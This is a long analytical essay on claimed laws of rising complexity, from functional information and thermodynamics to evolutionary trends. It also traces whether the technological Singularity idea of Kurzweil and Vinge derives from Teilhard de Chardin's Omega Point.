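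Functional information depends on how rare a given level of performance is. Let N be the number of possible configurations of a system, and M(Eₓ) the number that perform a function x at least as well as some level Eₓ. Then

I(Eₓ) = −log₂[M(Eₓ)/N].

An RNA strand ten units long, with four kinds of unit, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Suppose the function is sticking to a certain target, and 1,024 of the strands stick at least weakly. That is one strand in 1,024, so weak sticking has 10 bits of functional information. If only 32 strands stick firmly, firm sticking has 15 bits. If a single strand sticks best of all, sticking that firmly has 20 bits, the maximum for strands of this length. A function that every strand can perform has zero bits.

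The proposed law is that functional information will increase if many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. In the example, copying errors supply new configurations of the strand, and if an experimenter repeatedly washes away the strands that stick badly, the functional information of the survivors will rise from 10 bits towards 15. Functional information can also rise when the range of possibilities grows, for instance because the strands get longer.

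Wong and colleagues extend this reasoning to nonliving things by treating persistence as a function. A crystal persists because breaking it up would take a lot of energy. A star or a hurricane persists by keeping energy flowing through it. Living things do both, and they also benefit from inventing new functions, such as flight. About twenty minerals condensed from the gas around ancient stars, while the Earth now has more than 5,900, and new minerals often form when earlier ones are altered. The team considers Chaisson's account incomplete because it leaves out the role of information. Unlike a star, an animal can find new sources of energy by learning about its surroundings.

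### Could the law fail?

If selection means that better-performing configurations are more likely to last, then the ones that last will tend to perform better. Functional information rises with performance by definition, so the law is close to being true whatever happens. Most cases in which functional information fails to rise don't count against the law, because it applies only if there is selection. People have made a similar complaint about natural selection, but biologists can answer it by showing which inherited differences help an organism and by how much. Wong and colleagues need comparable measurements for stars and minerals.

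Functional information is very hard to measure. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) estimates it in a computer model of a primitive cell and explains that a rigorous figure requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. An RNA strand only 100 units long has about 10⁶⁰ configurations. Wong and colleagues admit that the calculation is not feasible for most complex evolving systems.

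Where biologists can estimate functional information, it sometimes goes down. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes this in an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce. When patients take drugs against the virus, the enzyme's functional information falls, then rises again as resistance evolves. The initial fall happens before the enzyme changes, because the drug has changed the conditions in which it works. A long-term rise therefore requires surroundings that do not change faster than selection can respond. Wong and colleagues discuss organisms that lose functions when a small genome is an advantage. They say this can still count as an increase in the information of the function under selection. If researchers may choose the function after seeing the result, they can nearly always find one whose information increased.

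The biologist Root-Bernstein objected that the phrase "selection for" does not match what selection means in biology. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, called this a matter of semantics and denied that any agent drives nature towards a goal. They are right about agents, but the difference is more than semantic. Ayala's bacteria could combine two rare mutations because the cells in which the second arose had inherited the first. Minerals have no descendants, so although a hard crystal outlasts a soft one, the next crystal to form does not inherit its hardness. Selection among minerals can sort what chemistry produces, and one mineral can be the raw material for another, but improvements cannot build up through copying as they do in living things.

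Wong and colleagues propose a test on Saturn's moon Titan, which has no known life. Sunlight breaks up methane in its atmosphere, producing hydrogen and acetylene. They suggest that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, sheets of carbon one atom thick, which hold hydrogen well. If that hydrogen then helped to make new methane, the graphene would help to sustain the chemistry that produced it. NASA's Dragonfly aircraft, due to arrive in 2034, could look for the graphene. The prediction is admirably specific, but a failure would count only against this chemical cycle, not against the law, and ordinary chemistry could also explain a success.

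Other researchers have begun to use the idea before anyone has tested it. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, from 2025, applies it to the evolution of entities inside the body and warns that the word "function" may mislead. The warning is wise, since what helps a tumour persist does not help the patient. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, from 2026, lists the law among the principles of biology and compares it to the second law of thermodynamics. That comparison is premature because nobody can yet measure the functional information of a whole animal, as engineers can measure the entropy changes in a steam engine.

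### What a flow of energy can build

Thermodynamics offers better evidence that order can arise without a purpose. The chemist Ilya Prigogine won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for his work on dissipative structures, patterns that exist only while energy flows through a system and degrades into heat. A hurricane, for example, lasts as long as it sits over warm water and soon dies out over land.

*Boltzmann's casino and the unbridgeable chasm in emergence of life research* (2023) describes a laboratory example. A liquid fills the gap between two upright cylinders, one inside the other, and a motor turns one of them. At low speed the liquid flows smoothly around the gap. At a higher speed it suddenly forms a stack of rings, each of which also rolls like a smoke ring, and at a still higher speed a finer pattern replaces the rings. The paper argues that the more organised patterns generally cannot arise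 directly from equilibrium and must develop from simpler ones. But more energy does not always bring more order, because the liquid becomes turbulent and the pattern breaks up if the motor turns fast enough.

Dissipative structures also do not build up complexity from one instance to the next. There is no reason to think that hurricanes are more elaborate than they were a billion years ago, since each one starts afresh. A steady flow of energy can explain why a pattern exists, but not why patterns should become more complex over time.

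The physicist Jeremy England hoped to explain this too. In 2013 he started from an established result about driven systems, which relates the probability of a change to the probability of the same change running backwards:

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the total entropy the change produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a change produces 10k of entropy, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its exact reverse. England applied this to bacteria and calculated a minimum amount of heat that a cell must release in order to copy itself at a given speed. He estimated that *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum.

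He then proposed what he calls dissipation-driven adaptation. If you shake balls in a tray that has hollows separated by ridges, a ball that gets a hard enough push crosses a ridge, loses its energy on the other side and has trouble getting back. Matter under a steady source of energy might similarly drift into arrangements by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy. Such arrangements would look well adapted to the energy source, even though nothing had reproduced.

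But the formula compares a change only with its reverse, not with other possible changes. A ball may never reach the hollow that would dissipate the most energy, because the ridge in front of it is too high. In 2018 the physicists Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes showed that molecular motors, biological clocks and sensory systems can work worse when they dissipate more energy.

Tests have given limited support. In 2017 England and Jordan Horowitz simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals in which only rare combinations could draw strongly on a source of energy, and the mixture tended to reach extreme combinations. In 2021 England and other colleagues studied a swarm of small robots with flapping arms. The robots settled into orderly patterns of motion that jostled them least, which is a different principle from absorbing the most energy. These studies show that driven matter can organise itself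 in response to what drives it, but nobody has yet shown that this process turns ordinary chemistry into life.

### Coffee and cream

Energy flows eventually run down, and as a closed system approaches equilibrium, its complexity can rise and then fall. The standard illustration is cream mixing into coffee. The cup starts with a layer of cream on a layer of coffee and ends with a uniform brown liquid, and both states are easy to describe. Halfway through, swirls of cream make the cup much harder to describe, although entropy has been rising all along.

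Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure this. They simulated a square grid that started with cream filling the top half and coffee filling the bottom half. At each step, the computer swapped a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed an image of the whole grid with an ordinary file-compression program, since a disordered image needs a larger file. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the image by averaging nearby cells, which removes random specks but leaves large features such as swirls. They then reduced the blurred image to three shades and compressed it, and they called the size of the resulting file "apparent complexity".

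Entropy climbed as expected, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was higher in larger cups, roughly in proportion to their width. The team noticed that part of the rise could be an artifact of the measurement. Where a smooth gradient crosses the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations flip cells back and forth, and the compression program counts these flips as structure. They used seven shades and a correction to reduce this effect. The peak then almost vanished in a simpler version of the model, where particles could pass through each other, but it survived in the main version, which they took as evidence of real complexity.

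The surviving peak was probably an illusion as well. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Aaronson reported within days that the mathematician Brent Werness had found a serious error. A 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that the main version never becomes complex either. Many particles wander through each part of the cup, so the shade of each part stays very close to its average, which a formula gives for every height and time. For the simpler version, anyone who knows the grid's width and the number of steps can therefore reconstruct the blurred image. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, those two numbers take only about 27 bits.

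Aaronson maintains that the general idea and the measure are sound but the team chose a bad example. Pouring and stirring create currents that draw real cream into tendrils, and the model has no currents. He suggested simulating a tendril whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail of cream. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) found a rise and fall in a similar model of an expanding gas, but it used a different measure, based on symmetry, so its finding cannot validate the original result. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) still offers only a heuristic argument for the rise and fall in a cup. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis nevertheless relies on the 2014 result as a demonstration when he predicts that the complexity of our world will soon decline.

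Aaronson and colleagues compare the cup with the universe. The universe began as a hot, nearly uniform plasma, and in about 10¹⁰⁰ years, after the last black holes have evaporated, it should be a thin, nearly uniform scatter of particles. Galaxies, planets and people exist between these two states. If this forecast is right, the rise of complexity is temporary, and a law that describes it is no basis for predicting an Omega Point or any other lasting outcome.

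The corrected result shows that a system can go from a simple start to a simple end without ever becoming complex, so rising entropy does not guarantee complexity along the way. Something has to keep the system from running straight down to equilibrium. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined universe without attractive forces, where matter just spreads out and cools. In our universe, gravity gathers gas into stars, and electrical repulsion between nuclei keeps the hydrogen in those stars from turning into iron all at once, so they can shine for billions of years. Complexity depended on these features of physics as well as the second law. We also can't tell from the second law when complexity will peak, and the universe's age of about 14 billion years is a negligible part of 10¹⁰⁰ years.

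### Choosing the measure

Critics can object that the direction of cosmic history depends on how one measures complexity. Chaisson once wrote that our galaxy was as complex as a tropical forest, but he now thinks this was a subjective impression and uses his figures to correct it. Using measurements to correct an impression is reasonable in principle. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of hot and cold, and then used them to correct it. But measures of complexity do not agree closely with each other the way mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers do.

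Chaisson replies that the alternatives are worse. Human beings have about 22,300 genes and an apple has about 57,000, so counting genes gives absurd results. Energy rate density, he argues, is easy to define and is the only measure that applies uniformly to stars, animals and machines. He is right about genes, but mass and temperature also apply to all these things, and nobody thinks they measure complexity. An electric kettle holding a litre of water weighs about two kilograms and draws up to three kilowatts, which gives it an energy rate density of up to 1,500 watts per kilogram, more than a hundred times that of a human brain.

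Wong and colleagues answer the charge that functional information is subjective by saying that it depends on context, which anyone can specify objectively. This works for one function at a time. Once we have chosen a target and a temperature, the number of RNA strands that will stick to the target is a matter of fact. But to compare a star with a cat, we would need a function that both perform. The obvious candidate is lasting a long time, and a star lasts far longer than a cat.

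Aaronson and colleagues have the best defence of their choice, which is how much to blur the picture. The physics suggests how to make it, because particles affect their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. Physicists make a similar choice when they define entropy. The team also considered sophistication, which needs no such choice and is roughly the length of the shortest description of an object's non-random features. But they show that sophistication almost never becomes large in a system that starts simply and follows a short rule, since the start and the rule already describe everything except the random details. By this measure, a universe with a simple beginning and simple laws might never become complex, whatever evolved in it.

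The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whom *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes, accepts that many systems cannot be ranked against each other by complexity. Suppose one system can survive situations A, B and C, and another can survive C, D and E. Neither is more complex in his sense, but a system that can survive all five is more complex than both. By this definition, change has a real direction wherever a system gains new abilities and keeps its old ones. The definition does not produce a single ranking from galaxies to computers, because a computer cannot do most of what a galaxy does.

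## Did the Singularity idea come from Teilhard?

Teilhard and Kurzweil both tell a history that runs from atoms through cells and brains to a planet-wide network of minds and machines, and both end it with something like God. Steinhart thinks Teilhard's ideas also influenced later writers on the singularity. He writes that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity in which human intelligence becomes superhuman. In his account, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler took up Teilhard's ideas, followed by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. If so, transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, are working within Teilhard's framework, many without knowing it.

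The best evidence that the Singularity idea came from Teilhard would be an acknowledged debt, or a peculiar feature of his work that a later writer had little other reason to include. The dates would also have to fit. Similarity alone is not enough, because two people who start from the same facts may reach the same conclusions. Scholars who want to know which manuscript a medieval scribe copied look for shared mistakes for the same reason, since two scribes can easily get a word right independently but seldom make the same odd mistake.

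Steinhart's claim that Teilhard came first is doubtful. Henry Adams predicted in 1904 that the progress of thought would become a vertical line. In 1929 the British physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which people replace their bodies with machinery, link their brains into compound minds and spread through space. Teilhard finished his main book about a decade later. Steinhart also sees a primitive version of Moore's law in Teilhard's remark that information technology was growing in geometrical progression, but Teilhard gave no doubling time.

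Some of the similarity between Teilhard and Kurzweil comes from how scholars arrange the comparison. Steinhart openly sorts Teilhard's history into Kurzweil's six epochs, but he lists only four stages that Teilhard observed: stars, planets, life and intelligence. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, counts six, starting with the formation of the Earth and treating the human species as a separate stage, and finds that they mirror Kurzweil's almost perfectly. Both lists fit Kurzweil's because any history from the Big Bang to the computer passes through matter, life and brains in that order.

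### The citation trail

Barrow and Tipler undoubtedly drew on Teilhard. Their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) has a section on him and borrows his term "Omega Point" for the final state of the universe. It proposes that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it exists, will never die out.

In *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, the philosopher Hallberg (1988) shows that the two men took more than a name from Teilhard. They thought he had failed because of factual errors that they could correct. They dropped his radial energy, since newer cosmology seemed to let life continue without it, and sent self-copying machines to the stars, whereas Teilhard had kept humanity on Earth. But they kept his idea of a closed space, replacing the round Earth that he needed to press minds together with a universe that stops expanding and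 collapses. They also had a physical reason for the collapse, which would supply energy, but Hallberg fairly calls the result a rewrite of Teilhard's drama on a cosmic stage. Astronomers have since found that the expansion is accelerating, so relying on a closed space comes close to being a mistake they shared with Teilhard.

Tipler later played down the connection. In the abstract of *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), he says his key concepts come from cosmology and computer science, "not from any religious tradition". The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg took the name as a reminder of Teilhard, while an encyclopedia article, *Omega Point Theory*, treats Tipler's theory as quite distinct from Teilhard's idea. Tipler's calculations may well be independent of Teilhard, even if Teilhard strongly influenced his choice of what to calculate.

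The link to Moravec is much weaker. Steinhart offers two of Moravec's books as examples of Barrow and Tipler's influence but quotes no passage in which Moravec credits them or Teilhard. Moravec was already writing about intelligent robots in the 1970s. In *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he starts from Darwinian evolution, "a process driven by blind chance", which makes progress by discarding its many mistakes and copying its few successes. He calls learning a faster kind of evolution. In his account, nothing draws this process forward as Omega does in Teilhard's. The idea that future computers could bring back the dead by simulating them is one of the most theological in this group of writers. Steinhart's references place it in Moravec's 1988 book, six years before Tipler's fullest account, so Moravec may have influenced Tipler here.

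Kurzweil read Moravec but used him largely for engineering, such as an estimate of how much computing the retina does. For the idea of a singularity, he credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge. According to Wiley, *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions Teilhard in its roughly six hundred pages. Wiley takes this as evidence that Kurzweil hid a debt, because he could hardly have missed the talk about Teilhard in the 1990s. But this argument can't be disproved, since a mention of Teilhard would also have counted as proof of the debt. Kurzweil's account also lacks Teilhard's distinctive idea that intelligence needs a closed space to press it together. Kurzweil instead describes intelligence spreading outwards through the universe.

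Vinge lists Barrow and Tipler's book at the end of his 1993 essay, but only among "other sources", and he doesn't cite it for any claim. Teilhard is not on the list. Vinge cites Moravec for his estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, and Freeman Dyson for his remark about God. He also lists Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, in which the minds of many worlds join in a single cosmic mind. Barrow and Tipler's book cannot be the source of Vinge's main idea, because he had published that idea in *Omni* three years before the book appeared.

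Science-fiction writers could encounter the idea of a cosmic mind without reading Teilhard. SF Encyclopedia's *Omega Point* lists several stories with similar themes, including Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), which came out three years before the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In Theodore Sturgeon's "To Marry Medusa" (1958), individuals may keep and strengthen their identities inside a hive mind, which is very close to what Teilhard hoped for.

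Some transhumanists acknowledge Teilhard. An essay from the think tank IEET names him alongside Tipler, Kurzweil and the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to raise the dead. The essay shows that a later reader found Teilhard's ideas appealing, but not where Kurzweil or Vinge got their forecasts. The available evidence clearly shows that Teilhard influenced Barrow and Tipler, but any influence on later writers is conjectural.

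### Huxley's word and the early internet

A second link is Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, finds the adjective "transhumain" in an essay that Teilhard finished in Peking in October 1937. In a 1949 reply to a UNESCO enquiry, Teilhard used the verb "transhumaniser" for a person reaching the limit of what he can be. He never wrote "transhumanisme", and Lambert infers that he did not intend to found a school or a movement.

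Huxley used "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture and made it better known in a 1957 essay, where he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The theologian Ilia Delio reports in *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe* (2020) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from Huxley. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

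It is hard to say who influenced whom. Teilhard had followed Huxley's writings since 1941, and the two became friends in 1946, when Huxley was taking charge of UNESCO. Lambert thinks Huxley's influence probably explains why Teilhard returned to this vocabulary in the late 1940s. Both men could also have found the word in Dante, who coined *trasumanar* in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human into the presence of God.

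Huxley passed on the hope that humanity would direct its own evolution, but not a forecast of machines that design better machines. The link through Huxley therefore helps to explain the name and ideals of transhumanism but not the Singularity. Steinhart notes that Bostrom's history of the movement mentions Teilhard only once, in passing. In a 2012 interview, *Katalyst vs. Singularity*, Kurzweil called the word "transhumanism" unfortunate and said that people would become "trans-biological" instead.

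Teilhard came back into fashion with the internet. *Wired* magazine ran an article about him in June 1995 titled "A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain". Jennifer Cobb's *Cybergrace* and Erik Davis's *TechGnosis* followed in 1998, and Wiley remarks that Teilhard almost seemed to have become Silicon Valley's patron saint. This revival came after Vinge's essay. It could have influenced Kurzweil, whose *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared in 1999, but nobody has produced a passage that shows it did. Davis wrote in *The Omega Network* (2008), on his Techgnosis site, that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the Singularity, but an idea can foreshadow a later one without being its source.

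### Three different endings

The likeness also weakens when we compare what the three men expected.

| | Teilhard | Kurzweil | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | Radial energy and the pull of Omega | Each stage builds the next, and firms compete | Rivals compete for every advance in automation |
| What converges | Human minds, on a personal centre | Human and machine intelligence | Nothing has to, though minds may merge |
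| What happens to persons | They survive and become more themselves | They live on, mostly as non-biological intelligence | They may die out, become components or outgrow themselves |
| What happens to matter | Mind leaves it behind | Intelligence fills it | Vinge leaves this open |
| Whether it can fail | No | There are dangers, but it is the universe's destiny | Yes, if brains turn out to be far beyond our hardware |
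| What lies past the threshold | Union with God | A universe that wakes up | We cannot know |
| When | Perhaps in several million years | 2045 | Between 2005 and 2030 |

Kurzweil and Vinge differ most sharply over what will happen to people. In *Katalyst vs. Singularity*, the interviewer quoted Vinge's phrase "the human era will be ended" to Kurzweil, who replied, "I don't describe it that way, at all". Kurzweil sees machines as part of human civilisation, so he believes people will remain human even when most of their thinking happens outside their biology.

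Vinge doubts that this promise could be fulfilled even in the best future. A mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing. He asks what fellow-feeling the later mind could have with the one it used to be. Kurzweil could answer that adults have outgrown the children they once were and are still the same people. That reply is reasonable for a mind that grows tenfold, but much less comforting for one that grows a billionfold. Teilhard avoids the difficulty by holding that union with Omega makes each person more distinct, which depends on a God who loves them individually. Davis, who has no such guarantee, asks how anything like a robust person would survive in the network.

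Steinhart's own comparison is the strongest evidence against simply equating Omega with the Singularity. He matches Kurzweil's Singularity to an earlier stage in Teilhard's scheme, when machines speed up their own growth and form one network around the Earth. Teilhard's critical point comes later, after humanity has merged with its technology, and takes minds out of matter altogether. He wrote of a passage "by translation or dematerialization, to another sphere of the Universe", and identified it with the parousia, the return of Christ. Teilhard did consider travel to Venus and beyond but, in Steinhart's reading, thought it a dead end. He expected intelligence to turn inwards rather than spread outwards and convert the stars, as Kurzweil expects.

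Steinhart tries to reconcile them with the hypothesis that matter rests on a deeper layer of infinitely powerful computers, into which minds could pass while remaining physical. The hypothesis is ingenious, and a modern admirer of Teilhard could believe it. But Teilhard had no such computers in mind, so it isn't evidence of what Kurzweil inherited from him.

### The theologians' objection

Delio argues that the transhumanist reading mistakes Teilhard's purpose. In a 2012 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, she says that he wanted "to deepen the whole biological process of life", not to transcend biological limits through technology. In her later paper, she explains that Teilhard distinguished well-being, which material progress can provide, from "more being", which comes with greater consciousness and closer union with others. Transhumanists hope to abolish suffering and death,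 but in Delio's reading of Teilhard, suffering belongs to an unfinished universe and can open people to love. The Center for Christogenesis, which Delio founded, drew the same contrast in 2026 when it argued that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI should have been bolder. It said that transhumanists use technology to escape or perfect the individual body, while in Teilhard's "ultrahumanism" technology serves to deepen a shared consciousness.

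Lambert also thinks it is unjustified to link Teilhard too quickly with today's movement. He stresses that for Teilhard, the transformation of humanity requires growth in love, respects the differences between persons, and leads to Christ.

Yet Lambert's own evidence makes Delio's denial hard to accept. In the 1937 essay, Teilhard called for biology and medicine to bring out "a superior human type" by selection, hormones, hygiene and other means. He asked how far the development of the strong should take priority over the preservation of the weak, and he described some of the lives hospitals save as the waste of life. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he expected people to control heredity, hoped that thought might "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself", and called for a "nobly human form of eugenics". Eight Jesuit censors examined the book's successive manuscripts and raised difficulties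 about evil and human origins, but Lambert reports that none commented on the eugenics.

Lambert calls this an internal contradiction, since Teilhard cannot consistently value every person and also treat the weak as a burden. Lambert would resolve it by giving up the eugenics and keeping charity as the test of any change to human beings. He is right to give up the eugenics, but the result is a corrected Teilhard. The historical Teilhard wanted to go beyond biological limits by technical means, as Steinhart says. Delio and Lambert are right that his goal was union with God, not longer or cleverer lives.

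### A secular Second Coming?

Even if Kurzweil never borrowed from Teilhard, both may have drawn on the same Christian expectation of the end of the world. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, defends a strong version of this thesis in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, quotes his claim that visions of the AI future borrow their worldview directly from Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Geraci finds four common features: a world split in two, a feeling of alienation from it, a new world that ends the split, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, likewise reads Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler as writers of eschatology, the theology of last things.

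Kurzweil fits the second half of Geraci's list well. He complains that our "version 1.0" bodies are frail, promises bodies that will last as long as we like, and expects the whole universe to change. He fits the first half less well, because he describes no war between good and evil and no judgement of the dead. Vinge hardly fits the list at all, because he doesn't promise rescue to anyone and thinks the world after the Singularity will be too strange for our usual ideas of good and evil to apply.

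Cole-Turner makes a more cautious comparison, between Kurzweil and the American evangelical Hal Lindsey, whose book *The Late Great Planet Earth* came out in 1970. Lindsey expected Christ to take believers up into the sky (the rapture), followed by seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace, and a new heaven and Earth. Both men expected the great change within a generation, in stages they thought they could know in advance. Cole-Turner also sees a resemblance to the rapture in a speculation that Kurzweil reports, in which advanced civilisations leave this universe for one they have made. But in Lindsey's story God causes the change and technology mostly makes things worse, whereas Kurzweil expects people to build the machines that start it, with a godlike intelligence arriving only at the end, as a product of the process.

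These parallels are real but weak evidence of direct borrowing. People in many cultures have hoped to escape death, and anyone who forecasts a great change will probably describe a before and an after. Sources other than Christianity were also available. Hallberg points to René Descartes, who in 1637 promised that science would bring mastery over nature, better health and relief from old age, and calls this a rival to the Christian story of salvation. Kurzweil's programme of nanobots and longer lives looks much more like Descartes's than like Lindsey's. Wiley accepts that Enlightenment thinkers shared the hope that knowledge would make us gods, but he regards that hope as theology too. If so, the thesis covers nearly everyone in the West who believed in progress, and it cannot explain why Kurzweil in particular expected a singularity.

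Even if the thesis is entirely true, it doesn't show that the forecast is false, because an idea's origin is separate from the evidence for it. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but that had no bearing on whether it was correct. Radio astronomers did much to settle that question in 1965, when they detected the radiation left over from the hot early universe.

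A religious ancestry can help explain why someone holds a belief more firmly than the evidence allows. Kurzweil's charts of computer prices support his expectation of cheaper computers but not his claim that the universe has a destiny, and an inherited hope is a plausible explanation of his confidence in that claim. Vinge's forecast shows much less of this excess confidence, since he described how it could fail. Lindsey suggested that the end would come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948, a period that ended in 1988. His failure is a good reason to distrust dates taken from scripture, but it isn't evidence against Vinge's, which he based on the improvement of hardware.

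## Does evolution drive life towards complexity?

Kurzweil and Teilhard both rely on the claim that life has evolved towards greater complexity, which can be tested against fossils and genomes. Nobody disputes that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, but there is disagreement about whether anything drove the increase.

### A wall and a random walk

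In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known reason to doubt that evolution drives life towards complexity. He expanded the argument into a book, *Full House*, two years later. The first living things formed from simple chemicals, so they had to be about as simple as a living thing can be. Gould called this lower limit the "left wall" of complexity, and bacteria have stayed close to it ever since. Organisms near the wall have little room to become simpler but plenty of room to become more complex. The complexity of the most complex organism therefore tends to rise over time, even if lineages gain and lose complexity equally often.

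The coin-tossing game shows how this works if lineages replace the players and complexity replaces their pennies, so that each lineage moves up or down by one at every step but never below zero. After n steps, the average complexity is about √(2n/π) − ½, and the share of lineages at zero is about √(2/(πn)). For a thousand lineages, this gives:

| Steps | Average complexity | Share at zero | Most complex lineage |
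|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 8% | about 33 |
| 400 | 15.5 | 4% | about 67 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 0.8% | about 340 |

Zero is the most common value in every row, as Gould's argument requires. But the share at zero keeps shrinking, while real bacteria show no sign of dwindling. A slight bias towards simplicity fits them better. If each lineage moves up 45% of the time and down 55%, the distribution eventually settles, with a share (1 − ρ)ρʳ of lineages at complexity r, where ρ = 45/55. About 18% of lineages are then at zero, and the average complexity stays at 4.5. But the most complex of a thousand lineages is at about 35, and the most complex of a million is at about 70. The maximum complexity can therefore keep rising as life diversifies, even though every lineage above zero is more likely to lose complexity at its next step than to gain it.

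Gould therefore objected to telling the history of life as a sequence of the most complex organisms of each era, from bacterium to trilobite, fish, dinosaur and human. Most of these are not ancestors of the next in line; fish, for example, did not descend from trilobites. Tracking only the largest species can be misleading in a similar way. The palaeontologist David Jablonski found that in 33 of 58 genera of fossil clams, the largest late species was bigger than the largest early one. But in 22 of those 33, the smallest species had shrunk or stayed the same size, so the range of sizes had widened without a general shift towards bigger clams.

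So the rising maximum is not evidence for a drive. There could still be one, because a wall and a bias towards complexity could operate together. To find out, biologists have to look at lineages that started well away from the wall and could become either simpler or more complex.

### How to detect a drive

In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, the biologist Daniel McShea (1996) defines complexity using two counts. The first is the number of different kinds of parts in a system, or of different interactions among them. The second is the number of levels of parts within parts, as when cells make up organs and organs make up an animal. Applying both counts to the finished body and to its development gives four types of complexity. These can vary independently, so a human might be more complex than a trilobite in one way and less complex in another, and McShea doubts that "more complex overall"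 means anything.

He deliberately leaves out function, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. There is a good reason for this, since defining complexity by the things humans do well guarantees that humans will rank highest. The drawback is that a complexity score doesn't measure how well an organism works.

In a driven trend, unlike the passive trend in the coin game, increases outnumber decreases within lineages. One way to tell the two apart is to track the complexity of a group's simplest members. If this minimum rises while the group is diversifying, a drive has probably raised complexity across the whole group. If it doesn't rise, the trend could be of either kind, since a weak drive leaves some lineages at the minimum.

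A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts the increases and decreases in complexity. The pairs must lie well above the boundary, because a lineage right next to it can only become more complex.

The subclade test compares a large group with the branches within it. In a passive trend, the whole group is lopsided, with many simple species and a long tail of complex ones, because the wall blocks one side. But a branch that began far out in the tail has no wall nearby, so it should spread evenly in both directions. If such branches are lopsided too, change itself is probably biased.

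### Backbones and shells

McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, treating a backbone as more complex the more its vertebrae differed from one another. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward*, he took six measurements of each vertebra in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, with about 30 million years between ancestor and descendant. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* that the sample was about 30 modern mammals and their ancestors. Most comparisons showed no significant change, and among the rest, decreases were as common as increases.

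George Boyajian and Tim Lutz found the same in ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid that lived in coiled, chambered shells. The walls between the chambers met the shell along lines that famously became more intricate as ammonoids evolved. Boyajian and Lutz measured how crinkled the line was in one specimen from each of 615 genera. The most intricate lines belonged to later ammonoids, but a descendant's line was as likely to be simpler than its ancestor's as it was to be more complex. Genera with intricate lines lasted no longer than the others.

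Discover concludes that random variation, not natural selection, produced the intricate lines. That does not follow, because the increases and decreases would also cancel out if selection favoured intricate walls in one lineage and plain ones in another. Every change in a passive trend may have a definite cause, as long as the causes don't all act in the same direction.

These results are also weaker evidence against a drive than they look. If 60% of changes were increases, a sample of twenty clear changes would reveal this bias, at the usual 5% significance level, only about one time in eight. Much smaller biases could matter over long periods. In the random walk above, lineages that moved up 51% of the time would have an average complexity of more than 200 after 10,000 steps, compared with 79 for unbiased ones. Reliably detecting a bias that small would take nearly 20,000 pairs of ancestors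 and descendants. When McShea reviewed the evidence for the whole animal kingdom in 1996, he rightly recommended "an emphatic agnosticism".

Larger samples have since given more mixed results. In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) studied 1,136 living species. Increases in complexity outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. But in the subclade test, only 25% to 32% of the total lopsidedness came from lopsidedness within the main groups, which is the sign of a drive. They conclude that the trend is mainly passive with a driven component. However, they estimated the complexity of ancestors from living species alone, which could not have revealed an increase that occurred at the same rate in every lineage.

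Their measure also differs from McShea's. It gives higher scores to spines whose vertebrae are spread more evenly across regions. A southern long-nosed armadillo, with seven vertebrae in the neck, nine in the chest and five in the lower back, scores 0.97 out of 1 for evenness. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has eleven more vertebrae but scores 0.69, because 23 of its 32 are in the chest. Whales score among the highest for the trunk because many have similar numbers of chest and lower-back vertebrae. But as whales adapted to the sea, their vertebrae became simpler in shape and more alike, which McShea would have counted as a loss of complexity.

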